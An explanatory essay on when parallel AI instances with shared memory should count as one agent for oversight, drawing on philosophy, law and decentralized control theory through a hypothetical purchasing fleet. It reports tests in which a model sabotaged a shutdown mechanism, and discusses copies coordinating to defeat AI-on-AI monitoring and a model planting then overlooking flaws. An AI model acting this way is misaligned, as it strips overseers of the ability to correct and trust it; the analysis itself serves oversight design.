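# When parallel AI instances with shared memory should count as one agent for oversight

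## What are parallel instances, and what can they share?

Parallel instances are copies of one AI model that run at the same time, each on its own task. A company might run a handful of them to review a piece of software, or several dozen to handle its purchasing, and it often lets them exchange information through shared files or notes that are kept after a task ends. The people who oversee such a system can watch, limit and answer for each copy separately, or they can treat the group as one agent. The choice matters because a note that one copy writes can change what another copy does, and an observer who looks at either copy alone may miss the connection.

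### From model to instance

A *model* is a trained neural network, defined by its weights, the numbers set during training. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so a model can draw information only from its weights and the text in front of it. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains this division. The text in front of the model is its *context window*, which holds the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or search results, and the model's own output. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the current Claude models have room for up to a million tokens (word fragments), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

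On its own, a model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the *harness*, lets it act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out with a tool, and the result goes back into the context for the next round. The tools often run in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment where the model can run code and edit files.

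An *instance* is one running copy of the model with its own context, and a *session* is one continuous run of an instance. Two instances of the same model have identical weights but diverge as their contexts do, and nothing in one context reaches the other unless some channel carries it. The record of a session can be fuller than the instance's context, because long tasks overflow the context window and the harness then has to summarise or drop older material. For this reason, the service described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* writes every event to a log outside the window, so a reviewer may be able to read material that is no longer in the instance's context.

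Writers disagree about what counts as one agent. In Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, an agent is a configuration (a model, its standing instructions and its tools), and a session is "a running agent instance". Reid and colleagues treat each running instance as a separate agent. Forty sessions started from one configuration are therefore one agent by Anthropic's definition and forty by Reid and colleagues' definition. Neither count depends on how much the sessions share, which an overseer would most want to know.

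Instances can also start other instances. An *orchestrator* divides a job and assigns each part to a *subagent*. In the system that Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* documents, the developer lists the subagents an orchestrator may call, and can include the orchestrator itself so that it delegates to copies of itself. Unless the developer turns the option off, the orchestrator can also define new subagents while it works. Each subagent works in a separate thread with its own conversation history, reports back, and stays available for follow-up messages. A session can have up to 25 threads at a time, and subagents cannot delegate further. For larger jobs, the orchestrator can write a program that runs many agents in the background, with no approval step before the run starts.

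Subagents have separate contexts but share almost everything else. All the agents in a session use the same sandbox, files and stored credentials. Qoder's *Managed Agents* documentation also describes shared files and separate histories, so the design is not unique to Anthropic. When a subagent saves a file, the others can find it, even if no one intended it as a message.

Much of the sharing in companies seems to be incidental in this way. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents, except in coding tools that hand work to subagents. Agents working for different employees could still share information through the documents, calendars and codebases they had in common.

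### What passes between instances

*Shared state* is anything one instance can change that can later affect another. The kinds in use differ in how long a change lasts and how far it reaches.

A read-only reference file, such as a style guide or a price list, is strictly speaking just below the bottom of the scale, since no instance can change it. If the price list has a mistake, every instance that reads it will work from the same mistake. But the mistake came from whoever wrote the list, and the instances cannot use the file to pass anything to each other.

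A *scratchpad* is a set of temporary working notes that several instances can read. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of this kind for the company's coding tool, in which a team of instances shares tasks and exchanges messages.

A *memory store* is a lasting collection of notes that instances read and write across sessions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the research, give a formal account that makes the effect of sharing easy to see. They represent memory as a state *M* that changes over time. Material from an agent's work, such as tool results or partial plans, goes through one step that selects what to keep and another that merges it with what *M* already holds. Before agent *i* acts, a retrieval step *R* picks out the part of *M* that bears on its situation. Leaving out the time index,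 the two relations are:

*mᵢ = R(M, oᵢ, Q)*

*aᵢ = πᵢ(oᵢ, mᵢ, Q)*

Here *oᵢ* is what the agent observes, *Q* is the task, *mᵢ* is the memory it retrieves, and *πᵢ* is its policy, the rule that maps those inputs to an action *aᵢ*. *M* has no index, so one memory state can serve every agent in the system. When agent 1 writes to *M*, agent 2 may retrieve something different and act differently, even though its own observations and task haven't changed. If the agents are instances of one model with the same instructions, they also share the same policy. They then differ only in their tasks, their observations and the memories they retrieve, and a shared store makes those memories more alike.

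Instances that share a store can influence one another even when designers restrict how they use it. *Parallel execution with shared memory*, from the agent software vendor Letta, describes three agents that examine the same code for security, performance and accessibility. Each adds its findings to a common archive and can search the others' findings, and a fourth agent compiles the report. The three cannot change existing entries, so they never overwrite one another, but an early finding can still influence a later search.

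The guide *Agent memory* from AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, warns against storing approved instructions and an agent's own inferences together without marking which is which, because a guess can then be treated as a rule. The risk is greater when several instances write to the same memory, since the instance that reads a guess may not be the one that made it.

Instances can use a code repository to share both their work and notes about it. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 instances to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. Each instance had a separate container and its own copy of the repository, pulled in the others' changes and sent back its own. Carlini gave them no orchestrator and no way to exchange messages. To claim a task, an instance wrote a small text file into a common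 folder, and if two instances claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. Carlini also told them to keep progress files up to date, and when stuck they often left lists of failed approaches.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, this produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The repository was enough to coordinate the 16 instances while the work came in separate pieces, but compiling the kernel was a single large task. Every instance hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so Carlini had to redesign the tests to give each instance different files to work on.

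*Fine-tuning updates* are the deepest form of sharing because they change the model's weights through further training. They affect every instance that loads the new weights, without the instance having to open a file. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the coding company Cursor trains new weights on users' reactions and can ship a new version as often as every five hours.

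### A memory store at work

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents a memory store that companies can use today. A developer creates the store as a collection of text documents, gives it a name and a description, and can fill it with reference material before any instance runs. The developer connects an instance to the store by listing it among the session's resources when creating the session. Nobody can add or remove a store while the session is running. A session can have up to eight stores, so a developer can keep separate ones for, say, each customer and each project.

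The store appears as a folder inside the session. For example, a store called "Demo Memory" appears at `/mnt/memory/demo-memory/`. The service adds a short note to the instance's standing instructions with the folder's location, the description and any directions from the developer, such as to check the folder before starting a task. The instance opens and edits memories with the same tools it uses for other files. The service saves the changes to the store and syncs them across all sessions that share it. Instances can read and write by default, though developers can restrict access, and the store keeps a history of earlier versions.

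Suppose sessions A and B run at the same time and share a memory folder. A saves a note that a supplier now delivers on Thursdays. The note becomes available to B while B is still working, but it enters B's context only when B opens the file. Until then, B may keep using what it read earlier. Anthropic's lesson on context describes software that instead inserts saved notes at the start of a new conversation, before the user's first message. With a folder, the presence of a note shows only that an instance could have read it. To find out whether it did, a reviewer has to check the session's log, where each read and write appears as an ordinary tool call.

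Instances may also write at the same moment. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, several agents can work on one store without overwriting each other. The documentation describes an optional safeguard for edits through the programming interface. The caller can send a fingerprint of the text it last read, and the edit then goes through only if the stored text still matches. This protects a note from accidental erasure, but notes in different files can still contradict each other.

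Material can also enter shared memory without any working instance writing it there. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the memories for later use. Developers can review its changes or let them take effect automatically.

Companies want shared memory because it lets other sessions use what one session has learned. In the launch announcement, the online retailer Rakuten, a customer of the vendor, credits memory with a 97 percent cut in first-pass errors. The announcement is marketing and gives no method for the figure, so it is better evidence of memory's appeal than of the size of its benefit.

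### Three oversight functions and their units

*Monitoring* means following instances' actions closely enough for a person to understand them and step in. *Permission limits* determine what instances may read, send, change or spend, and when they must wait for approval. *Accountability* means tracing an outcome to the actions that caused it and to a person or organisation responsible for those actions. Reid and colleagues discuss closely related practices, which they call oversight, authorisation and attribution, and argue that interaction between agents makes each harder. All three need a *unit of oversight*, the thing that the monitoring, limits or responsibility apply to.

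Anyone setting up monitoring has to decide where the record begins and ends. A monitor that reads only one session may see a note arrive from the memory store without seeing the events that led another instance to write it. Reading every session would include those events, but the monitor would have to find them in far more text. Anyone intervening also has to decide which instances to act on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system, and concludes that a consent screen before the work starts is insufficient because someone must be able to withdraw permission midway. But stopping one instance does not remove the notes it has left for the others.

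A permission limit, such as a rule that "an agent" may spend $1,000 a day, is incomplete until the company specifies whose spending to add together. Singapore's framework for AI agents, as FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI* summarises it, recommends limits on agents' autonomy and on their access to tools and data. Applying these limits also requires a way to tell agents apart. The unit of oversight can be smaller than an instance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes that humans approve individual tool calls, seeing each call with its arguments and the sources that influenced it.

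*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than that purpose needs, and an expiry date. Anyone filling it in must first know what counts as one entry. Carlini's compiler would need nearly 2,000 entries if each session counted, but only one if the whole project did. A single entry would identify the owner but wouldn't help anyone find the session that introduced a fault. NIST, the US standards body, has not yet settled the matter, and its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks industry how a company might identify its agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the aim as tracing an action first to the software identity that performed it and then to the human who delegated the permissions.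 Those two steps could well require different units.

Reid and colleagues in effect already use more than one unit. They argue that some failures arise only from interaction, so governance has to address the whole system, and they also want an identifiable party to answer for each agent. The two positions are compatible as long as the three functions don't have to use the same unit.

### The purchasing fleet

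A hypothetical company handles its purchasing with a *fleet*, meaning all the instances that one operator runs as a single deployed system. The fleet has 40 instances of one model. Each has its own context and task, and all 40 can read from and write to the same memory store.

Some instances read emails from suppliers. Others read private company records, such as budgets and the terms of existing contracts. The rest send messages and place orders, and orders of up to $500 go through without human approval. The instances that read email can't access the private records, and neither of the first two groups can place orders. But any instance can leave a note in the store, and an instance that places orders can open it.

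## What would make several instances one agent?

The purchasing fleet has 40 instances, one set of weights and one memory store. Whether it contains one agent or 40 depends on what makes two instances the same agent. The question rarely comes up with people, because each person has one body, one stream of memories and one set of aims, but in a fleet the number of agents can depend on which of these we count.

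### Senses of sameness

Someone who asks whether "the same AI" placed two of the fleet's orders last week could mean any of six things.

| What two actions may share | What that means | In the purchasing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One model produced both. A looser version also counts models fine-tuned from the same original | Yes, for all 40 instances |
| Context | Both came out of the same running text | No, each instance has its own |
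| Activations | Both depend on the same internal computations | Only over identical opening instructions |
| Memory | The processes behind both could use the same stored notes | Yes, for all 40 |
| Reward | Training scored the two actions together | Only if the company trains the fleet on joint results |
| Role in training | Both belong to a type of task that training rewarded in the same way | Unknown without the developer's records |

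A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes as it reads. Current language models compute them at each position in a text from what comes before it, so two copies that start from identical instructions have essentially identical activations until their texts diverge. An overseer learns little about the fleet from this similarity, since another company's instance with the same instructions would share it.

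Shared computation matters more when the same context is used for two jobs. Suppose an instance writes a program, and the developer then adds a request to check it for security flaws. Whatever the model computed while reading the original task can influence both the writing and the checking. In the worst case, that includes a signal to plant a flaw and then overlook it. Placing new instructions at the start of the text for the checking step changes all the later computations, so the check no longer uses the ones that influenced the writing, even though the program under review is the same.

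The other senses can be separated just as easily. Developers could have models from two companies take turns in one conversation and train both on a single score. The models would have different weights but share a context and reward. Or one model could play three characters in a game, with each character's moves trained only on that character's score. The characters would share weights, context and activations, but training would not directly reward one character's moves for helping another.

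Shared memory is the strongest reason to call the purchasing fleet one agent. If the fleet learned in March that a supplier was unreliable and still acts on that in June, the knowledge was probably stored in the shared memory, because the March sessions have ended and ordinary use does not change the weights. One could therefore think of all the contexts that use one memory as a single AI, with shared knowledge and more scope for shared plans, although they may not have a shared plan.

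*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) goes further and defines the agent as the lasting combination of identity, memory and executable code. It treats the model and the harness as replaceable, and does not treat a provider's transcript of the conversation as the core of the agent. By this criterion, the 40 instances could be 40 processes of one agent, provided the company has given them one identity as well as one store. Copying complicates this definition, and the paper raises the question of whether two processes with the same memory are both the original. If the company copied the store for a second office, the two fleets would have the same past but would start to differ as soon as either saved a new note.

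### Threads and personas

Philosophers have approached the problem by asking what a person is talking to in a conversation with a language model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, answers that it is a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of that conversation. Congdon (2025) quotes the definition in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. Successive replies may come from different machines, or even different models. One stretch of processing is the successor of another if it receives the conversation so far as its context, and a thread is a chain of such successors.

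Chalmers reaches this view by ruling out alternatives. He rejects the model because it is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently across conversations. He rejects the hardware because one conversation can move between servers and one server can handle many conversations. He also rejects a model running on a single conversation, because a provider can switch models halfway through without the user losing the thing they were talking to.

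On the thread view, the purchasing fleet has 40 agents, and the shared store does not merge them, because a note carries much less than a conversation. But this is a difference of degree. Chalmers describes the successor relation as roughly one of memory, and instances can pass on more or less of what they have. If an email-reading instance saved its whole transcript and an ordering instance loaded it as context, the ordering instance would seem to continue the email-reading one. If five instances loaded it, the thread would have five continuations. Ordinary notes fall between a full transcript and no connection.

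Congdon doubts that threads last through even one conversation. A developer could in principle alternate between two models at every token, and Congdon expects, without having tested it, that the reply would still be coherent. Congdon concludes that threads, if they exist, exist at the scale of single tokens. That may be right as metaphysics, but units that small are too small for anyone to use in overseeing a fleet.

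Beckmann and Butlin (2026) give a different account in *Where is the Mind?*, based on what a model carries forward within a conversation. As the model reads, it stores internal information about each token, and later predictions draw on that information directly. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the prediction made at token 101 uses 64,000 of these links, one for each of 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers at each of 100 earlier positions. The links can carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", the model activated a representation of "rabbit" before it began the line. A different model taking over halfway would have to reread the text and form its own plan, and might end the line with another word. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count a different model as a different mind, while Chalmers does not.

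The same mechanism explains why a memory store carries little by comparison. An instance that reads a note builds its own internal state from the words, so it doesn't receive any plan that the first instance never wrote down. The gap narrows as the note gets longer. According to Beckmann and Butlin, a model that rereads a full transcript produces nearly the same activations as before, so two instances with the same weights and the same complete history would be near duplicates.

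Beckmann and Butlin also consider *personas*, stable characters with broadly coherent values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train for. In one study they rely on, researchers prompted three open models to play 275 roles and recorded their activations. Four dimensions accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles in Google's Gemma 2, compared with 19 in Llama. Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They edited the stored activations from its earlier replies. Asked ten times who it was, the model answered "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and "language model" every time with it. The result is preliminary and concerns one model, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through those stored activations.

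They derive two further ways of counting. On the *instance-persona* view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so the purchasing fleet has 40 minds, or more if an instance changes character during its session. On the *model-persona* view, every stretch in which a given model adopts a given persona belongs to one mind. The fleet then has a single mind, which it shares with every other company that runs the same model as the same assistant. If a supplier uses that assistant to write its emails, the buyer and the supplier are one mind, so this view can't be used to draw a boundary around the fleet.

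Two users can also tell a single persona contradictory things. Beckmann and Butlin reply that one mind might have independent branches whose beliefs differ because their experiences do, much as a person's beliefs differ over time. In the purchasing fleet, the branches may not stay independent, because two instances can leave contradictory notes in the store for a third to find. Beckmann and Butlin do not choose between the views. The model-persona view in particular depends on personas having natural boundaries, and the evidence for that is still partial.

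Even a reliable way to recognise a persona would not identify an instance. Loi (2026) points out in *This Is So Claude!* that different systems can have the same character, and that a system can persist when its character changes. An auditor who finds an email in the fleet's usual style learns very little about which of the 40 instances wrote it.

### The aspen comparison

Pando, an aspen clone in Utah, has some 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from a single root system, and is by some estimates the largest organism on Earth. Felling one trunk leaves the rest standing, which is a reason to count 47,000 trees. The shared genes are a reason to count one, but by that test a cutting planted on another continent would also be part of the same tree. Counting by shared roots would exclude the cutting, but it would include a branch grafted on from a different tree.

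In the purchasing fleet, the instances correspond to trunks, the weights to genes and the memory store to roots. Another company's copy of the model corresponds to the distant cutting, and an instance of some other model with access to the store corresponds to the graft. A biologist can know all these facts about Pando and still have no single answer to how many trees there are, because which facts matter depends on why they are counting.

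An overseer who expects AI systems to be individuals in the way people are can overestimate how coherent a system is. If one purchasing instance describes its priorities, another may describe different ones after reading a different email, so one instance's answer is weak evidence of what the fleet will do.

Counting instances as separate agents can also hide coordination. Copies with similar training may act in concert without exchanging messages, because each can treat its own inclination as evidence of what the others will do. This affects safety methods that set one AI to check another as if they were opponents in a game, because game theory's predictions depend on who the players are. A person holding a toothpick in each hand can stage a sword fight but will struggle to have a real one, because the same person knows what both hands will do. This reasoning is by analogy and does not show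 how often copies coordinate in practice, but it is a reason to check whether an oversight plan still works if the boundary between agents is not where the plan assumes.

### Counting by goals

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, need a count for a particular purpose. They argue that the law will have to deter AI agents directly, because the people who run them cannot foresee or watch every decision. A penalty deters only if it falls on whatever made the decision. They call the sorting this requires "thick" identity: dividing AI systems into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals. ("Thin" identity only ties an action to a responsible human.)

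Their argument uses the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. In one version, Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, so punishing Anna has no effect on Betty, and the law has to treat the twins as two agents. In the other version, both twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to things Betty did, or transfer her property to Betty before a court can seize it. Only a penalty on both will deter them, so the law has to treat them as one agent. The right count depends on the twins' goals, since their bodies are the same in both versions.

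Suppose the company catches an ordering instance breaking a rule to get lower prices, and shuts it down. If the instance's goal was for the company to get cheap parts, however it got them, the shutdown does little to hinder that goal, because another instance can read its notes and carry on. The goal might instead be *indexical*, meaning it is achieved only if this particular agent achieves it. Most people who want to climb Kilimanjaro would not be satisfied if a friend did it instead. An instance with an indexical goal would lose something by being shut down, even if its notes and weights survived.

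There is some evidence about which kind of goal models have, but it is hard to interpret. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the added text also stressed that the shutdown was permanent, which alone could have increased resistance.

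They give six reasons why counting agents is hard. An instance can start a *swarm* of copies, and it may be impossible to tell where one bundle of beliefs and desires ends and another begins. Models from different companies can work together on one task. Developers can replace an agent's weights, instructions and context piece by piece until nothing of the original remains. Some instances exist for one short job and others for years. A copy may inherit only the weights, or the instructions and conversation too, so two copies can each continue a different part of the original. Finally, observers have to infer goals from behaviour, and two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals.

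### Hidden goals and different users

The last of those difficulties is the most serious for a count based on goals. If nobody can see a goal, an overseer may be unable to tell which version of the twins they are dealing with. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a partial solution and formalizes it mathematically. It calls a group a collective agent when treating the group's joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what the group does. This test does not require anyone to look inside the members.

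Behaviour alone still leaves many goals possible. Anything, even a brick, can be described as an agent whose goal is satisfied equally by every outcome. That description is never wrong, but it predicts nothing, so Jørgensen and colleagues set such cases apart by asking whether behaviour changes when circumstances do. The company could run a similar test by changing the prices it shows the fleet in a test environment and checking whether orders across all 40 instances shift as one buyer's would. A positive result would support treating the fleet as a collective agent for that kind of decision, though it would not reveal a unique goal.

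Their work also raises a problem for grouping instances by shared goals. They analyse a standard learning system with two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts the reward those actions will bring. The actor aims for a high prediction, and the critic aims for an accurate one. Neither aims at the reward itself, but together they behave as one agent that does. Similarly, the instances in a purchasing fleet that summarise emails, look up budgets and place orders could have different goals and still behave together like a single buyer.

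Researchers can also measure integration without specifying a goal. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses information theory to distinguish groups of language-model agents that act as a unit from loose collections of individuals. Its results come from a single task, so they do not yet provide a threshold that a company could use in purchasing.

Conversely, shared memory can make instances look more unified than they are. Suppose some of the 40 work for the engineering department, which wants parts quickly, and others for finance, which wants them cheaply. Both groups read the note that a supplier now delivers on Thursdays. Engineering's instances order on Wednesday to save time, while finance's wait for a better price. The two groups share knowledge but serve different goals, so by the goal criterion they are at least two agents.

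An older criterion, which Arbel and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Locke, gives a less definite answer. Under it, mental states belong to one thinker if they tend to interact with one another and with no others. An instance in the fleet can combine what it knows with anything another instance has written to the store, but not with what exists only in the other's context. The 40 instances are therefore partly unified, and become more so as they write more to the store and read more of what the others wrote.

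### What to oversee as one

Perhaps none of these criteria is correct for every purpose. Beckmann and Butlin allow for this, and cite an argument by Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt that the right level for counting language models varies with the context. For a company, it is more useful to know which instances it has to consider together to prevent a given failure, and it can often work that out without deciding how many agents it has.

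Suppose an instance that reads private records saves a note in shared memory with the highest price the company would pay for a part. Another instance reads the note while negotiating and mentions the figure in an email to the supplier. Both were doing their jobs. They needed no joint plan or common goal, and they could have been running on different models. A reviewer who checked each session separately might see only a routine note and a routine email. The reason to examine the sessions together is that information passed between them through shared memory, and this reason holds even if the instances are two separate agents.

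Goals matter most where oversight works through incentives, as in the law that Arbel and colleagues have in mind. A software limit that blocks an order over $500 works regardless of the instance's goals.

Weights matter more when a company wants an independent check. It might add a 41st instance to review orders and keep it away from the memory store so that it does not inherit a mistaken note. If the reviewer runs on the same model, it may still share the blind spots of the instances it reviews. A reviewer built on another company's model is less likely to share them, but it can still pick up the mistaken note if it reads the store for background.

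## When does a team with shared memory act like a single decision-maker?

Control engineers studied teams like the purchasing fleet long before language models existed. The nodes of a sensor network or a power grid also pursue one objective while each knows things the others do not. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) proved that when such a team has a shared memory, an analyst can treat it as a single decision-maker without any loss. The members can run on different models, because the proof depends only on what each of them knows, what all of them know, and whether they want the same outcome.

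### Two clues about a shipment

Suppose a shipment is equally likely to be on time or late. One purchasing instance decides whether to order replacement parts, and another decides whether to reschedule the factory. Each has one clue about the shipment, which is correct with probability 0.8, and the clues' errors are independent. The team succeeds only if both decisions are right for the shipment's actual status.

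If they share nothing, their best strategy is for each to follow its own clue. Both are then right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04. With the remaining probability of 0.32, only one prepares for a late shipment.

If the first instance writes its clue to the memory store and both instances follow it, they succeed whenever that clue is right, which has probability 0.80. The second instance ignores its own clue, but a single agent with both clues would do no better. The clues agree with probability 0.68, and both are right with probability 0.64. They contradict each other with probability 0.32, and the agent can then only guess, which adds 0.16 to its chance of success, for a total of 0.80.

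One note is therefore enough to make the pair perform like one fully informed agent. It also raises the share of cases in which both act on a mistake from 4% to 20%. Because the two then never disagree, an overseer can't detect these mistakes by comparing their actions.

How much the note helps depends on the penalty for disagreeing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a version with two rescuers and two doors, where each rescuer gets a signal that is again right 80% of the time. The rescuers score 10 if both enter the door with the victim and lose 10 if both enter the empty one. If they lose 2 points for splitting up, each should follow its own signal, for an average of 5.36. If they lose 20, they do better to ignore their signals and always take the same door, for an average of 0. A planner who saw both signals would average 6 in either case, and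 so would two rescuers who both followed one shared signal.

### The coordinator

The general result uses a few symbols, all of which refer to a single step of the work.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the purchasing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| *X* | The true state of the world | Whether the shipment is late |
| *Pᵢ* | What only instance *i* knows | Its own emails, records and earlier steps |
| *C* | What every instance knows | Notes that all of them have read |
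| *Uᵢ* | The action of instance *i* | An order or a message |
| *Z* | What the instances add to *C* after acting | New notes |
| *Γᵢ* | A rule that turns *Pᵢ* into an action | "Follow your own clue" |
| *Π* | Probabilities for *X* and all the *Pᵢ*, given *C* | How likely the shipment is to be late, and what each instance has probably seen |

Each instance starts with a rule that turns everything it knows into an action:

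*Uᵢ = gᵢ(Pᵢ, C)*

Nayyar and colleagues then imagine a coordinator who reads *C* and nothing else. This coordinator exists only in the analysis and has nothing to do with the orchestrators in real fleets. It cannot see *Pᵢ*, so it cannot simply name the right action for instance *i*. It can, however, issue a *prescription* *Γᵢ*, which lists an action for everything *Pᵢ* might contain. The instance looks up its own case:

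*Uᵢ = Γᵢ(Pᵢ)*

The two descriptions are equivalent, in that the instances take the same actions and incur the same costs under the same chance events. Filling in the current contents of *C* in each instance's original rule gives its prescription, which is a function of *Pᵢ* alone. In the other direction, every instance knows *C*, so each can work out what the coordinator would have prescribed, and no separate coordinator is needed.

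The coordinator's own problem is one that mathematicians already know how to state. It is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which one agent acts repeatedly with incomplete information about a changing state. Here the hidden state consists of *X* and everything the instances know privately. The coordinator's observations are the new notes, and its action is the set of prescriptions. After each step it updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and it finds the best prescriptions by working backwards from the last step:

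*Π′ = η(Π, Γ, Z)*

*V(Π) = min over Γ of E[ℓ(X, U) + V′(Π′)]*

A prime marks the next step, *η* is the update, *ℓ* is the cost of the current step, and *V* is the lowest expected cost from now on.

Suppose the note about the shipment reads "late". The coordinator now believes with probability 0.8 that the shipment is late. The first instance has no private clue left, so the coordinator picks one of two actions for it. The second has four possible rules: always assume late, always assume on time, follow its clue, or do the opposite. In the best of the eight combinations, both instances assume the shipment is late regardless of the second instance's clue, and they succeed with probability 0.80. If the second instance follows its clue instead, the probability drops to 0.64.

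The more information *C* contains, the more the coordinator resembles an ordinary agent. If all the instances have identical information, the prescriptions reduce to plain actions, and the team is a single agent that can do several things at once. If the shared memory stays empty, the coordinator learns nothing during the work and has to fix every rule in advance. A fleet with a memory store falls between these cases, and becomes more like a single agent as its instances share more of what they know through it.

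### How hard it is to plan for a team

The equivalence does not make the coordinator's problem easy. An instance with two possible clues and two possible actions has four possible rules, so 40 such instances have 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, combinations of rules at every step. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) calls a direct solution generally impractical and, like several other recent projects, relies on approximations instead.

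Part of the difficulty is unavoidable. A single agent that sees the whole state can find its best plan in polynomial time, which grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). Planning is then PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that with two or more agents who observe different things, the problem becomes NEXP-complete (NEXP stands for nondeterministic exponential time). No polynomial-time method can solve it, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

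The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Each agent sees one of two squares picked from an enormous grid and chooses a tile for it. The agents lose a point if their tiles break the matching rules, for instance if the squares are neighbours and the tiles' edges clash. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if they have agreed in advance on a tiling of the whole grid that follows the rules. Finding such a tiling is extremely hard.

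Communication can remove this obstacle. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added messages to the model and proved that if messages carry no penalty, planning for a team is PSPACE-complete, the same as for one agent. (Both results date from the early 2000s.) Without a penalty, the agents can tell each other everything they observe, and this is never worse than saying less, because an agent that knows more can always act as it would have acted knowing less. In the tiling puzzle, both agents would know both squares and only need to choose two tiles that fit. If messages can carry a penalty, the general problem is NEXP-complete again.

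Researchers already describe teams of language models in these terms. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026), for example, treats agents with separate contexts as a decentralised POMDP. Messages between such agents use few resources, but each one takes up room in the context of any instance that reads it.

Language models also fail to pool what they know when they are free to talk. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) used tasks in which the facts known to every member suggested a wrong answer, while the facts scattered among the members together supported the right one. A single agent with all the facts could solve every task. According to *Consilience* (2026), groups of models repeat many of the failures seen in groups of people, who spend more time on what everyone knows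 than on what only one of them knows.

### Where fleets depart from the model

The result holds only if the coordinator has a single objective. If engineering's instances optimise for speed and finance's for savings, the coordinator has no common objective, so the result fails. Counting agents by their goals can split a fleet for much the same reason.

Conflicting aims also limit what a note can convey. Garrido-Merchán restates a result by the economists Crawford and Sobel. In their model, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and a receiver acts on the sender's report. The sender wants the receiver to act as if the number were higher by an amount *b*. If both behave strategically, the sender can credibly report only which of *N* ranges contains the number, where *N* is at most the largest whole number for which 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1. With *b* = 0.05 there are at most three ranges, and with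 *b* = 0.25 the receiver learns nothing from the report. Instances trained to be honest might report accurately anyway. But if a company trained its engineering instances only on engineering's results, their notes about how urgently they need a part could become similarly imprecise.

The instances must also follow rules that someone chose for all of them together, so that each knows what the others mean by a note. Identical weights do not guarantee this. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and can use a light to tell Bob which. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can instead give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which is the best choice for a pair that has not agreed what the light means. As Alice, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let Bob see the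 animal in about 75 percent of cases. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical instance, it did so in only about 5 percent. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did use a consistent code and could coordinate with itself.

The experiment ruled out any agreement beforehand, but a company can put the code in every instance's standing instructions. Even a general instruction helped. When Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models consistently chose to pay.

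Copies can also clash because they are too similar. Sudhakara and Nayyar (2023), in *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information*, consider two agents that should take different actions, as when two purchasing instances notice the same shortage and only one should order. They always clash if both follow the same fixed rule on the same information, and half the time if each flips a coin. A coordinator could avoid every clash by giving them different rules. Instances therefore need separate roles or a way to claim tasks, like the text files in Carlini's compiler project.

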